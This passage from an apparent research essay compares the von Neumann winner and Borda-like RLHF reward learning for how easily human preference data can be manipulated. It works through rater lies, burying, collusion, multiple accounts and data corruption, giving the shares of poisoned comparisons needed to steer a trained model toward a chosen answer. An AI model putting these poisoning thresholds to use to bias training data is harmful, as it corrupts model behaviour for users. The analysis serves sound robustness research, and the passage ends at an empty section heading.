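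Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite list of alternatives. They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to offering each person a menu of achievable policies, which depends only on the other people's reports, and deploying the policy that person likes best. Everyone's menu has to lead to the same policy, and it is difficult to say which menus do.

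## When does lying pay under the von Neumann winner?

If the honest preferences have a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is a policy that always gives that response, and a rater acting alone can't gain by upsetting it, as measured by pairwise comparison. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy is a lottery, and with three responses nearly every rater can improve their odds by lying.

### Lying inside a cycle

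Brandt and colleagues give an example with five raters. Raters 1 and 2 rank a, b, c; raters 3 and 4 rank b, c, a; and rater 5 ranks c, a, b. The cycle formula gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Response b beats c by four to one, while a beats b and c beats a by three to two, so a gets 60% and b and c get 20% each.

This is a poor result for rater 4, who likes a least. The table shows two lies that improve it.

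| Rater 4's report | a against b | b against c | c against a | Probability of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (honest) | 3–2 | 4–1 | 3–2 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| c, b, a | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| c, a, b | 4–1 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 20%, 20%, 60% |

The lie in the last row is the one Brandt and colleagues use. It moves 40 percentage points of probability from rater 4's last choice to their second choice, and their favourite keeps its 20%. The new lottery is better by stochastic dominance, so rater 4 gains no matter what values they attach to the three responses. They gain even though the lie ranks their favourite, b, last. This doesn't lower b's probability, which depends on the contest between c and a, where rater 4 still votes honestly.

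The lie works because b beats c by a wide margin, so the lottery must give a high probability to a, the only response that beats b. When rater 4 votes for c over b, that margin shrinks and a's probability falls. Voting for a over b then widens a's win over b, which raises c's probability in the same way.

In the middle row, rater 4 marks only one pair falsely, b and c, and this lie also beats honesty by stochastic dominance. Rater 4 should prefer the bigger lie if they value c at more than halfway between b and a, and the smaller lie if they value c at less than that.

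Similar lies work in any three-way cycle. Suppose a beats b by a margin x, b beats c by y, and c beats a by z, and one rater's false mark changes a margin by d. A rater whose ranking follows the cycle, such as b > c > a, can put their second choice above their first. This lowers y, so the probability of their last choice falls from y/(x + y + z) to (y − d)/(x + y + z − d), and the other two rise. A rater whose ranking runs against the cycle, such as b > a > c, can put their last choice above their second. This raises z, so the probability of their favourite rises from z/(x + y + z) to (z + d)/(x + y + z + d), and the other two fall. In both cases, the rater gets a lottery that stochastically dominates the one from honest marking.

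The second kind of lie always works, because it only enlarges an existing majority. The first kind works only if b still beats c afterwards, so with an odd number of raters, b must lead c by at least three votes when everyone votes honestly. If every rater follows the cycle and every lead is a single vote, there can be only three raters. So with three responses and an odd number of raters that is at least five, some rater can gain by lying whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

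According to Brandt and colleagues, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker showed in 2022 that, for larger sets of responses, a rater can manipulate maximal lotteries in most profiles that have no weak Condorcet winner. A profile is a complete list of the raters' rankings, and a weak Condorcet winner is a response that may tie with others but loses to none. The result uses the pairwise-comparison test. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) points out that estimates of how often manipulation is possible depend on which rankings the researcher assumes to be likely and on the numbers of voters and candidates. A result that holds for most profiles in a model may therefore not hold for most prompts in a real dataset.

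Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, showed that with four or more responses, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof, even if every rater spaces their values in the same way from first choice to last. This holds for any spacing, including one where raters care about little except their favourite.

How much a lone liar gains depends on how close the contests are. If 400 raters rank a, b, c, another 400 rank b, c, a, and 200 rank c, a, b, the honest lottery is the same as with five raters, but one rater who switches from b, c, a to c, a, b moves only 0.2 percentage points of probability from a to c. If we instead add 498 pairs of raters with exactly opposite rankings to the original five, each pair cancels out. The leads remain one, three and one vote, so a single rater out of 1,001 can still move 40 points. Such near-ties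 on every comparison will be rare for responses that differ clearly in quality, but may be common for paraphrases.

### When the honest outcome is certain

When Ana buried green in the earlier example, her lie replaced a certain winner with an even lottery, which was no better for her by pairwise comparison. More generally, Brandt and colleagues state that no single rater gains from lying, as judged by pairwise comparison, if either the honest outcome or the outcome after the lie is a single response with probability 1. They call this weak PC1-strategyproofness, where PC1 stands for pairwise comparisons in which at least one outcome is certain.

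A short argument explains the guarantee and gives a limit for groups. Suppose response w beats every rival by a margin of at least m, and a share s of the raters, all with the same ranking, misreport. In the resulting lottery, let B be the total probability of the responses the liars truly prefer to w, and W the total probability of those they like less.

The liars already support the better responses against w, so lying can't weaken w there, and w still beats each of them by at least m. They also support w against the worse responses. By changing sides, they can turn a margin of m for w into a margin of at most 2s − m against it. The new lottery is a von Neumann winner of the reported preferences, so it must at least tie with w. Therefore

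(2s − m) · W − m · B ≥ 0.

By pairwise comparison, the liars gain only if B is larger than W. Under the inequality, this can happen only if 2s − m > m, so the liars' share of the population, s, must exceed the honest winner's smallest margin, m.

A single rater among n has a share of 1/n. If n is odd, the smallest possible margin is also 1/n, so one rater can never meet the condition. The same reasoning, with the honest and false reports swapped, applies to lies that turn a lottery into a certain outcome.

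If n is even, margins can be zero, and the argument needs an extra condition. Suppose w ties with both x and y, x beats y, and the developer's procedure returns w with probability 1. A rater who ranks x first, w second and y third can report y above w. Then y beats w, and every von Neumann winner gives x some probability and y none, so the rater gains by lying. Brandt and colleagues therefore require that the rule return a single response with probability 1 only if that is the only von Neumann winner. In this example the honest preferences produce several von Neumann winners, so the procedure would have to return a mixture.

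The guarantee applies only to raters who judge lotteries by pairwise comparison, and Ana's lie can still raise her expected utility.

### Groups that overturn a Condorcet winner

Groups can meet the condition on s and m quite easily. Suppose 30% of raters rank x, w, y; 25% rank w, x, y; 30% rank y, w, x; and 15% rank x, y, w. Response w beats both x and y by 55% to 45%, so it wins with certainty if everyone is honest. Now suppose the first group buries w by reporting x, y, w. Response y then beats w by 75% to 25%, while w still beats x by 55% to 45% and x beats y by 70% to 30%. The lottery on this cycle gives w 40%, x 50% and y 10%, so the liars' favourite, x, rises from zero probability to become the most likely response.

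The result depends on how many of the group lie. The last column of the table uses expected utility and assumes that the liars value x at 1 and y at 0.

| Share of all raters who lie | w | x | y | The lie pays if w is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% | no effect |
| 7% | 74% | 7% | 19% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |

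If fewer than 5% of raters lie, w still beats y and the lie has no effect. Between 5% and 10%, the liars overturn w's majority over y, but this helps y, their last choice, more than it helps x, so they are worse off by pairwise comparison. Above 10%, which is w's margin over each rival, they gain.

This lie fails under the variant of the von Neumann winner that uses only majority verdicts. That variant gives each response in the cycle a third of the probability, so the liars are no better off than with w. Hoang (2017) proved in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* that, under this variant, when there is a Condorcet winner, no group of raters with the same ranking, however large, can gain by pairwise comparison. Such a group can reverse only verdicts it honestly agrees with, so the liars like any response that newly beats w less than w. The new lottery must put at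 least as much probability on responses that beat w as on responses that lose to it, so it is at least as likely to give the liars something worse than w as something better.

Hoang also proved a partial converse. If no pair ties and the margins over all pairs add up to less than 1, any rule that uses only the margins and gives this protection must produce the same lottery as the majority-verdict variant. A developer who lets the size of the margins influence the policy, as ordinary NLHF does, therefore gives up the protection. But under the variant, a few raters can shift the policy a lot by reversing a close verdict.

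Groups can manipulate the von Neumann winner even when preferences are very orderly. Hoang gives an example with 15 raters and three responses that fall along a line, such as a short, a medium and a long one. Every rater likes a response less the further it is from their favourite length. Seven raters rank them short, medium, long; three rank them medium, short, long; three rank them medium, long, short; and two rank them long, medium, short. Medium beats short by 8 to 7 and long by 13 to 2.

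If the seven report short, long, medium, then long beats medium by 9 to 6, medium beats short by 8 to 7, and short beats long by 10 to 5. The margin-based lottery gives medium 5/9, short 3/9 and long 1/9. The seven liars therefore get short, which they prefer to medium, three times as often as long, which they like less than medium. Under the variant, each length gets a third, so the liars gain nothing. Hoang proved that when honest preferences lie on a line like this, the variant resists manipulation by any group, even one whose members disagree with each other.

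Without such a structure, mixed groups can defeat the variant as well. Hoang's proof uses seven raters and four responses, including this case:

| Number of raters | Honest ranking | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, w, z | x, y, z, w |
| 1 | z, x, w, y | z, x, y, w |
| 1 | x, w, y, z | honest |
| 2 | y, w, z, x | honest |
| 2 | z, w, x, y | honest |

When all seven raters are honest, response w beats every other response by four to three. If the first two raters lie and rank w last, w loses to y and z, and the variant gives x, y and z a third each. Each liar prefers two of these three to w. The margin-based von Neumann winner gives x 1/7 and y and z 3/7 each, so each liar gets something better than w with probability 4/7 and something worse with probability 3/7. By the single-rater guarantee, neither could have gained alone. Hoang proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule prevents all manipulations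 of this kind. Adding pairs of raters with opposite rankings doesn't change the margins, so two colluders can be enough in a much larger population if w wins every contest by one vote.

In all of these examples, the liars win by creating a cycle. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, studied the case where neither honest nor false reports can create one. Choosing the Condorcet winner is then strategyproof even by stochastic dominance, and it resists manipulation by any group. If a lie changes the winner from w to v, some liar must have moved v above w, and that liar honestly prefers w. But developers can't count on this protection, because nothing stops raters from submitting comparisons that form a cycle. With an odd number of raters, allowing even one more profile can leave random dictatorships as the only strategyproof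 rules that let every response win for sure in some profile.

### Joining the vote or staying away

Under some voting rules, raters can do better by not voting. Moulin proved in 1988 that every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule has this defect when there are enough voters and options. The von Neumann winner doesn't have it under pairwise comparison. Let p be the winning lottery when a given rater abstains, and q the winning lottery when they vote. In the total count, q can't beat p without the rater, and p can't beat q once the rater joins, because each is the von Neumann winner in its own case. The rater's own ranking must therefore favour q or treat the two as tied.

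The argument also covers groups if we add up their members' pairwise comparisons of p and q. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) proves more generally that a rule that maximises its participants' total welfare never lowers the total welfare of a group that joins. Individual members of a mixed group can still lose. A person who submits the same honest ranking from many accounts can't lose by this test, and may gain a lot.

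Joining may not help a rater, though, because an extra ranking often leaves the Condorcet winner unchanged. Brandt and colleagues also report that the defect Moulin found persists under stochastic dominance, so raters with certain values can still have a reason to abstain.

The guarantee also assumes a complete ranking, which is a bigger limitation for language models because a rater may see only one pair of responses to a prompt. Suppose a sixth rater joins the five-rater cycle. They prefer b to c and c to a, but they see only b and c, and they honestly mark b as better. The share of raters who prefer b to c rises from 4/5 to 5/6, which increases the margin from 0.6 to 0.67. The probability of a, this rater's last choice, rises from 60% to 62.5%, while b and c fall from 20% to 18.75% each. The rater would have been better off skipping the question, however strongly they prefer b to c or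 c to a.

### What a liar needs to know

Lying in a cycle helps only if the rater knows which way the cycle runs. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a rater who ranks b first, c second and a last gains by marking c above b. In the reverse cycle, c already beats b, and a's probability rises with the size of that win, so the same false mark makes a more likely and both b and c less likely. If there is no cycle and b is a narrow Condorcet winner, the lie can stop b, the rater's favourite, from winning with certainty.

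A contractor who sees two responses on a screen knows none of this, but someone with a public dataset of comparisons can estimate the margins and may not need to study many responses. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. The three-response formula is therefore often a fair guide, as long as the lie doesn't bring another response into the lottery.

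A group also has to know its own size. In the example with w, x and y, an organiser who hopes for 20% of all raters but gets only 7% helps the group's last choice most. Each member therefore has to trust that enough others will lie too.

Liars also have to predict how others will react. When the first group buries w in that example, half the probability goes to x, the last choice of the 30% who honestly rank y, w, x. This second group can respond by reporting w, y, x instead. Response w then beats both rivals by 55% to 45% again, and the first group's lie achieves nothing. If the first group was honest after all, w wins anyway, so the counter-lie doesn't hurt the second group in either case.

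*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes this kind of reasoning as a drawback of manipulable rules, since voters spend effort anticipating each other's ballots when they could have spent it on the decision itself. Lederer adds a fairness concern, because learning other people's preferences and working out the best lie takes resources that some voters have more of than others. For a chatbot, this favours organised campaigns over ordinary users.

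### Does randomness discourage lying?

Lanctot and colleagues say that maximal lotteries avoid some of the manipulation that affects deterministic voting rules, because they are probabilistic. The example with short, medium and long answers partly supports this. Hoang used it to criticise the Schulze method, a deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule under which the seven liars are certain to get the short answer. Under the von Neumann winner, they get it only a third of the time and risk getting the long answer, which they like least. If they value short at 1 and long at 0, lying helps them only if they value medium at less than 0.75.

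Hoang argues that real voters may be more risk-averse than pairwise comparison assumes, which would make them even less willing to give up a certain Condorcet winner for a lottery. This is plausible when the honest outcome is certain, but in a cycle the honest outcome is already a lottery. Rater 4's lie in the five-rater example improves that lottery without adding any risk of a worse response.

Risk aversion can even encourage lying. In the earlier cycle with twenty raters, the lottery chose a with 50% probability, b with 10% and c with 40%. If the six raters who prefer b > c > a instead report c > b > a, then c beats both rivals by 11 to 9 and wins for certain. The six lose a 10% chance of their favourite but remove a 50% chance of their last choice, a trade that cautious raters would probably like.

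The risk also matters less when the same lottery runs many times. Brandl and colleagues note that risk-averse voters may prefer a sure outcome when a procedure runs only rarely, because they can't rely on the law of large numbers. A deployed chatbot may answer similar prompts millions of times. If someone wants it to repeat a political narrative, a 50% probability of that response means the narrative appears in about half of the answers, so little uncertainty remains to discourage lying.

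## When does lying pay under Borda-like reward learning?

Under the von Neumann winner, the best lie depends on which way a cycle runs, but a simpler lie works under RLHF. The fitted reward ranks responses by average win rate, so a rater can help their favourite by marking its main rival as worse than everything else, including responses they think are poor. This is called burying, and it is the lie Ana used against green. Under the Borda count, it works even when there is no cycle to create or exploit.

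### Burying red

In the colour example, two raters rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. If everyone ranks honestly, red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6. Blue's three supporters already rank it first, so they can help it only by lowering red's score, which they can do by ranking red below green.

| Blue supporters who rank red last | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
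| 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Tie |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Blue |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Blue |

With two liars, the fitted rewards are about 0.54 for blue, 0.27 for red and 0 for green, so RLHF with a weak penalty would train the model to answer blue.

Blue is the von Neumann winner even if everyone is honest, so blue's supporters have no reason to lie. Three of the five raters rank blue first, so it beats both rivals whatever red's two supporters report.

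### How large a group needs to be

Suppose raters rank m responses, with first place worth m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place 0. Every honest rater ranks w first and x second, while a group with a share s of the raters truly ranks x first and w second. If the group reports sincerely, each member gives x one more point than w and each honest rater does the opposite, so x wins only if the group makes up more than half the raters.

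If the group ranks w last instead, each member puts x ahead by m − 1 points. Response x now beats w if

s(m − 1) > 1 − s, which simplifies to s > 1/m.

No other response can win, because everyone still ranks x above all the weaker ones. With ten responses, nine honest raters cancel one liar, so the group needs to be just over 10% of the raters, or 112 liars against 1,000 honest raters.

The same lie achieves nothing under the von Neumann winner. If the group makes up less than half of the raters, a majority prefers w to every other response, so w wins with certainty. If it makes up more than half, x wins without any lying.

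One person with many accounts can act as the whole group. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses false-name-proofness, meaning that nobody can benefit from using several accounts. Neither rule has this property, but in this example the person would need 112 accounts under Borda and 1,001 under the von Neumann winner.

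The 1/m threshold holds only if honest raters rank x second, right behind w. If they rank x in place j, each of them gives w a lead of j − 1 points over x. The group then needs a share of more than (j − 1)/(m + j − 2), and it must also rank the other responses that honest raters prefer to x near the bottom.

| Honest raters' place for x | Share needed, 3 responses | 10 responses | 100 responses |
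|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| Third | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| Fifth | – | 31% | 4% |
| Last | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Burying therefore works best when the answer the group wants to promote is already a popular runner-up. If most raters hardly mind a political slant, a small group could replace a good answer with a similar one that has the slant. To promote an answer that every honest rater puts last, the group would need to make up half the raters under either rule.

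The example also overstates how well the von Neumann winner resists manipulation, because all the honest raters agree on w. When honest raters disagree, w may have only a narrow majority over some rival, and a smaller group can then create a cycle by lying. In the earlier example with w, x and y, a group of just over 10% could gain this way.

### Adding weak responses and copies

Adding weak responses to the pool makes burying more powerful, because each one gives the liars another response to mark above w. Honest raters can't offset this, because they mark both w and x above each weak response. If everyone is honest, the added responses don't change the winner in this example.

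A similar threshold applies when some responses appear more often in the pool than others, and so count for more as opponents. Let w and x together make up a share q of the pool. When the group buries w, x beats the weak responses every time but w beats them only a share 1 − s of the time, so x gains s(1 − q) on w. In comparisons that involve only w and x, x falls behind by (1/2 − s)q. Adding these up, x wins if

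s > q/2.

The group needs more than 45% of the raters if w and x make up 90% of the pool, but only 5% if they make up 10%. A group that can submit responses as well as judgments can therefore reduce the share of raters it needs by submitting bad responses.

Adding copies of an option can also change the result, without anyone lying. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 52% of a dinner party prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and the option with the most first places wins, the 52% split their votes between the floors and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

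Under Borda, copies can have the opposite effect. Suppose that 52 of 100 people prefer the Indian restaurant to the Chinese one, and that everyone finds the Chinese restaurant's upstairs floor slightly worse than its downstairs. The 48 people who want Chinese food rank downstairs, upstairs, Indian, and the other 52 rank Indian, downstairs, upstairs. Downstairs gets 148 points, the Indian restaurant 104 and upstairs 48, so the Chinese restaurant wins even though most people prefer the Indian one. With more slightly worse copies, an option can win with the support of just over 1/m of the voters, where m counts all the options, including the copies. The threshold is the same as for burying because the option's supporters honestly rank its rival below every copy.

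Conitzer and colleagues say that Borda "badly violates" independence of clones, the principle that adding a copy of one option shouldn't affect the others. They consider the principle important for chatbots, whose responses are often very similar. Halpern and colleagues add that the number of variants of an answer depends as much on how a developer samples and filters responses as on what people prefer.

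Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, as described earlier, and also give no probability to most weak responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set, the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. Maximal lotteries give no probability to anything outside this set. Liars can therefore use a weak response only if they have enough votes to make it tie with or beat a member of the set.

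This immunity doesn't extend to near-copies. Suppose *a* beats *b*. Adding a reworded version of *b* that loses to *b* but beats *a* creates a cycle, so *a* no longer wins with certainty, even though no rater has lied.

The immunity also depends on what raters report, because a liar can rank other responses between two copies. It gives no protection against lies that don't involve copies, such as rater 4's lie in the five-rater cycle.

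### When burying backfires

When a rater buries a rival, other responses move up, and one of them may win. In the colour example, suppose all three of blue's supporters rank red last. If red's two supporters expect this, they may rank green first to stop blue. Green then wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for red, even though all five raters prefer red to green.

Liars can also overshoot even if the other side doesn't react. Conitzer and colleagues use an example with 23 voters to show how voting rules can disagree. Four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. Under Borda, C beats B by one point. The nine voters who rank B first can lower C's score by reporting B, A, C, but if all nine do so, A, their last choice, wins with 29 points to B's 24 and C's 16.

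| How many of the nine lie | Borda points for A, B, C | Borda winner | Von Neumann winner's probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 24, 25 | C | 27%, 64%, 9% |
| 2 | 22, 24, 23 | B | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| 3 | 23, 24, 22 | B | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 5 | 25, 24, 20 | A | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Under Borda, the lie elects B only if two or three of the nine tell it. Once five do, A, their last choice, wins. The range is this narrow because, with only three options, every point that C loses goes to A. With more responses, the liars could spread these points over several weak ones, and having too many liars would be less of a danger.

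Under the von Neumann winner, burying C hurts the liars from the start because it reduces C's margin over A, and B's probability in this cycle is proportional to that margin. A voter who ranks B, C, A would do better to report C, B, A, which raises B's probability to 78%. So a group that doesn't know which rule the developer uses can't be sure that burying will help.

### Do raters behave like voters?

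Siththaranjan and colleagues base their claim about raters' incentive to misreport on their Borda theorem and on a 1998 article on the Borda count by the philosopher Michael Dummett. These sources support the claim that some raters could gain by lying, but they don't show how often. The paper's language-model experiments mix comparisons that raters made under two sets of instructions and don't involve deliberate lying.

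The paper also shows that a response's Borda count is the average, across raters, of the percentile at which each rater places it. This helps explain why burying is so effective, because a rater who buries their second choice moves it from near the top of their scale to the bottom, and the average reflects the whole drop.

Conitzer and colleagues show the same weakness in numerical ratings. Suppose a rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. If the first rater reports 3, the mean is 5. If they report 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think is right. The median is 6 either way, so the rater would gain nothing by lying if the median were used.

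As Conitzer and colleagues say, the median is strategyproof only if each rater's sole aim is to bring it closer to their own rating. But a rater may care more about which response wins. Suppose three raters score responses w and x, and the developer picks the one with the higher median. The first rater honestly gives x a 9 and w a 7. The other two give w an 8 and a 4, and x a 5 and a 6. Response w wins with a median of 7 against 6. If the first rater instead gives w a 0, its median falls to 4 and x wins.

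In several ways, raters are less able than voters to manipulate the result. A voter in a Borda election ranks every candidate, but a rater may see only one pair of responses to a prompt. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and only eight of these pair w with a weak response, so a rater who judges one random pair has only an 18% chance of being able to bury w.

Even then, x isn't on the screen, so the rater has to guess that it is w's main rival. A rater who doesn't know which responses could win should probably answer honestly, because a false answer takes a win from a response they like and gives it to one they like less.

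This protects against lone raters more than against groups. The preference matrix records only shares, so it doesn't matter whether each liar ranks all ten responses or judges a single pair. If liars supply 11% of the judgments on every pair and always rank w lower, they exceed the 10% threshold.

The liars also don't need to choose which pairs they rate, because an organiser can tell them all to mark down a certain kind of answer whenever it appears. If the developer samples pairs uniformly, each false mark lowers w's total and leaves x's unchanged. Their marks on pairs without w neither lower w's total nor offset the false marks.

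Conitzer and colleagues describe a basic form of RLHF in which a single rater ranks the responses to each prompt. No one can outvote that rater on that prompt, and different raters' opinions are combined only when the reward model learns from many prompts at once.

Raters may also not know the rule, and Conitzer and colleagues say that voters who don't know the rule or other people's preferences may have less incentive to manipulate. But they warn that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance, and they compare relying on it to security through obscurity in computing.

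*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes research on repeated auctions in which the seller keeps adjusting the rules in response to past bids. Bidders can learn to exploit these adjustments without fully knowing how the seller makes them. Raters would find this harder, because a bidder learns the result of each auction, while a rater may wait months for a new model and still not know what their own marks changed.

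An and Du also report that neural networks trained to predict election winners often behave like the Borda count, even when their training data comes from other voting rules. A developer who replaces the standard reward model with a learned voting rule might therefore get one that still rewards burying.

Voters and raters may differ most in motive. The theory assumes that people care which response wins, but many contractors are paid for each comparison and may never use the model. The incentive to lie is probably strongest for raters with a political or commercial stake and for users who give feedback on a chatbot they rely on.

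### Is the best lie hard to compute?

A group that wants to lie still has to work out what to report. Computer scientists study this as a decision problem: given everyone else's points and the number of liars, can the liars make a particular candidate win?

A single liar can easily work out how to vote. They put their favourite first and rank the others in reverse order of their current points, so that the strongest rival comes last. If this doesn't make their favourite win, no other ranking will.

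The problem is much harder with two liars. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of candidates. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger also published a hardness proof in 2011. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with just two liars and two honest voters, if one honest vote counts more than the other.

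The 2011 proof constructs elections in which two liars put their favourite first and each must then give the scores 1 to n to the n rivals, one score per rival. Rival i can receive at most X(i) points from the two liars without overtaking the favourite. These limits add up to the total number of points the liars must give away, so they need two orderings of the numbers 1 to n that add up to exactly X(i) for every rival i. Deciding whether such orderings exist is a known NP-complete problem.

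Real groups will rarely face such a tight fit. A group with more members than it needs has room for error, and burying w in the earlier example takes no calculation. The problem is also easy when there are few responses. With three responses, a liar who puts their favourite first has only two possible rankings, so a group of 100 has 101 plans to compare.

The proof also assumes that the liars know exactly how many points everyone else has given each candidate. Raters usually don't know this, which is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the computation.

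The hardness result may not apply to standard RLHF, because raters mark separate pairs and the developer may not check that each rater's marks form a consistent ranking. If the developer samples pairs uniformly, the liars only need to compare total wins. They mark x as the winner whenever it appears. Each of their other marks gives a win to one of two rivals, and they need to divide these wins so that no rival overtakes x.

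This is the same problem as working out whether a sports team can still finish top of its league, given the matches left to play. Standard network-flow algorithms solve it quickly, even with many teams. The computation becomes hard again only if the developer requires consistent rankings.

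## How much corrupted data does it take to change each outcome?

The liars described so far can't weaken a winner against a response they prefer, because their honest marks already favor that response. An attacker, who can reverse other people's marks or add false ones, doesn't have this limit.

The breakdown share is the smallest share of corrupted raters or comparisons that changes the outcome. Voting theorists measure this as a number of votes and call it the margin of victory. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows how to estimate it from a sample of ballots.

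### Unseating a Condorcet winner

Suppose w is the Condorcet winner and its smallest margin, over a rival x, is d. The share of raters who prefer w to x is then (1 + d)/2. If an attacker reverses a share f of all the marks on this pair, w loses f and x gains f, so the margin falls to d − 2f. Response x overtakes w when

f > d/2.

An attacker may instead add false raters. With N honest raters, w leads x by dN votes, so the attacker needs more than dN false ones. As a share of the enlarged pool, that is more than

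d/(1 + d).

For a margin of 0.02 (51% to 49%), the attacker must reverse just over 1% of the marks or add enough new ones to make up just under 2% of the enlarged pool. For a margin of 0.5 (75% to 25%), the figures are 25% and 33%. An attacker who instead deletes marks favouring w must delete more than dN of them, twice as many as they would need to reverse, because each reversal also adds a vote for x.

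The attacker only has to reverse w's closest contest. In a pool of language-model responses, the closest rival may well be a paraphrase of w. If the paraphrase beats all the same responses as w, reversing that contest replaces w with a near-copy, and users would hardly notice. A low breakdown share matters more when the response that gains differs in substance from w.

### Unseating a Borda winner

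For Borda, the corresponding number is g, the gap in average win rate between the winner, w, and the runner-up, x. A false rater does the most damage by ranking x first and w last, which gives x an average win rate of 1 and w an average of 0. If false raters make up a share e of the enlarged pool, the gap becomes (1 − e)g − e. It is negative when

e > g/(1 + g).

An attacker who corrupts existing raters needs more than g/2 of them, provided that enough raters honestly rank w first and x last. Corrupting any other rater changes the gap less, so the attacker would need to corrupt more raters.

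These are the formulas for the Condorcet winner with g in place of d. When every honest rater puts x right behind w, g is 1/(m − 1) and the condition on false raters becomes the 1/m threshold for burying. With only two responses, g equals d, so the same amount of corrupted data changes the outcome under both rules. Kim and colleagues criticise both rules for how they behave in this case. If slightly more than half the raters prefer one response, both policies always give it, but they switch completely to the other if support for the first falls just below half.

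An attacker who can edit individual marks doesn't need to corrupt whole raters. Reversing a share f of the marks between w and x lowers w's average win rate by f/(m − 1) and raises x's by the same amount, so x overtakes w when f > (m − 1)g/2. Reversing marks between w and a third response narrows the gap only half as much, because x's average stays the same.

The product (m − 1)g is w's lead over x in total win rate, and it has two parts:

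(m − 1)g = d + T.

Here d is w's margin over x, and T is how much better w does than x against all the other responses, which is the sum of P(w, b) − P(x, b) over every third response b. If x is w's closest rival under both rules, w stops being the Condorcet winner when a share d/2 of the marks on the w–x pair is reversed, and stops being the Borda winner when that share reaches (d + T)/2. Borda therefore withstands more of these reversals if T is positive and fewer if T is negative. If T is 1 or more, even reversing every mark that favours w over x won't change the Borda winner.

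### A near-tie that decides the lottery

The difference can be very large. Suppose 100 raters have these rankings:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | w, y, x |
| 39 | x, w, y |
| 10 | y, x, w |
| 6 | w, x, y |

Response w beats y by 90 to 10 (a margin of 0.8) and x by 51 to 49 (0.02). Response y beats x by 55 to 45 (0.1). Both rules choose w because it is the Condorcet winner and has the highest average win rate, at 70.5% compared with 47% for x and 32.5% for y.

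Now an attacker reverses two of the 100 marks between w and x, so x leads w by 51 to 49. This creates a cycle, and the cycle formula gives x a probability of 0.8/0.92, or about 87%. Under Borda, w still wins easily, and x overtakes it only when the attacker reverses more than 23.5% of the marks on the pair.

| Share of w–x marks reversed | w | x | y | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | w |
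| 2% | 11% | 87% | 2% | w |
| 10% | 9% | 74% | 17% | w |
| 24% | 7% | 59% | 34% | x |

Even a narrow lead over w gives x much of the probability, because w is then needed only to keep the lottery from losing to y, which beats x. Since w beats y by a wide margin, one part of w to eight parts of x is enough, which leaves w with a small share.

An attacker who wants to promote x should also stop soon after the tie, because a larger lead for x over w raises y's probability and lowers x's. To make x certain to win, the attacker must reverse more than 5% of the marks between x and y as well, so that x beats both rivals.

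A defender of the von Neumann winner could reply that the attack does little harm by the rule's own standard. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves that the worst expected margin of any fixed lottery changes by no more than the largest change in a single margin. The attacker changed one margin by 0.04, so on the honest preferences the new lottery can't lose to any response by more than 0.04. It loses to w by about 0.035, so raters would prefer w to a draw from the lottery 51.7% of the time.

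Borda has a similar guarantee for average win rate. If an attacker reverses 2% of the marks on every pair, each average win rate moves by at most two percentage points, so the new winner's true average is within four points of the best. But neither guarantee limits the loss by the other rule's standard. In the example, the average win rate of the policy's answers falls from 70.5% to about 49%. If x has a political slant that the attacker wants to spread, 87% of the answers now have it, no matter how evenly raters split between x and w.

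Breaking a majority doesn't always have such a large effect. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) describes an option c that beats every other option 51% of the time. Another option, b, loses to c but beats all the rest every time. The von Neumann winner always picks c, while Borda picks b if there are enough options. If an attacker reverses 2% of the marks between c and b, b becomes the Condorcet winner. If the attacker instead reverses 2% of the marks between c and one of the weak options, this creates a cycle, but the von Neumann winner still picks c 96% of the time.

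There is a simple formula for this when the cycle has three responses. If x has just overtaken w, and y loses to w but beats x, then w keeps a probability of about

M(y, x) / (M(w, y) + M(y, x)).

If y beats x by a wide margin, w keeps most of its probability, but w keeps little if y barely beats x. If no response beats x, w's probability drops to zero.

### When Borda breaks first

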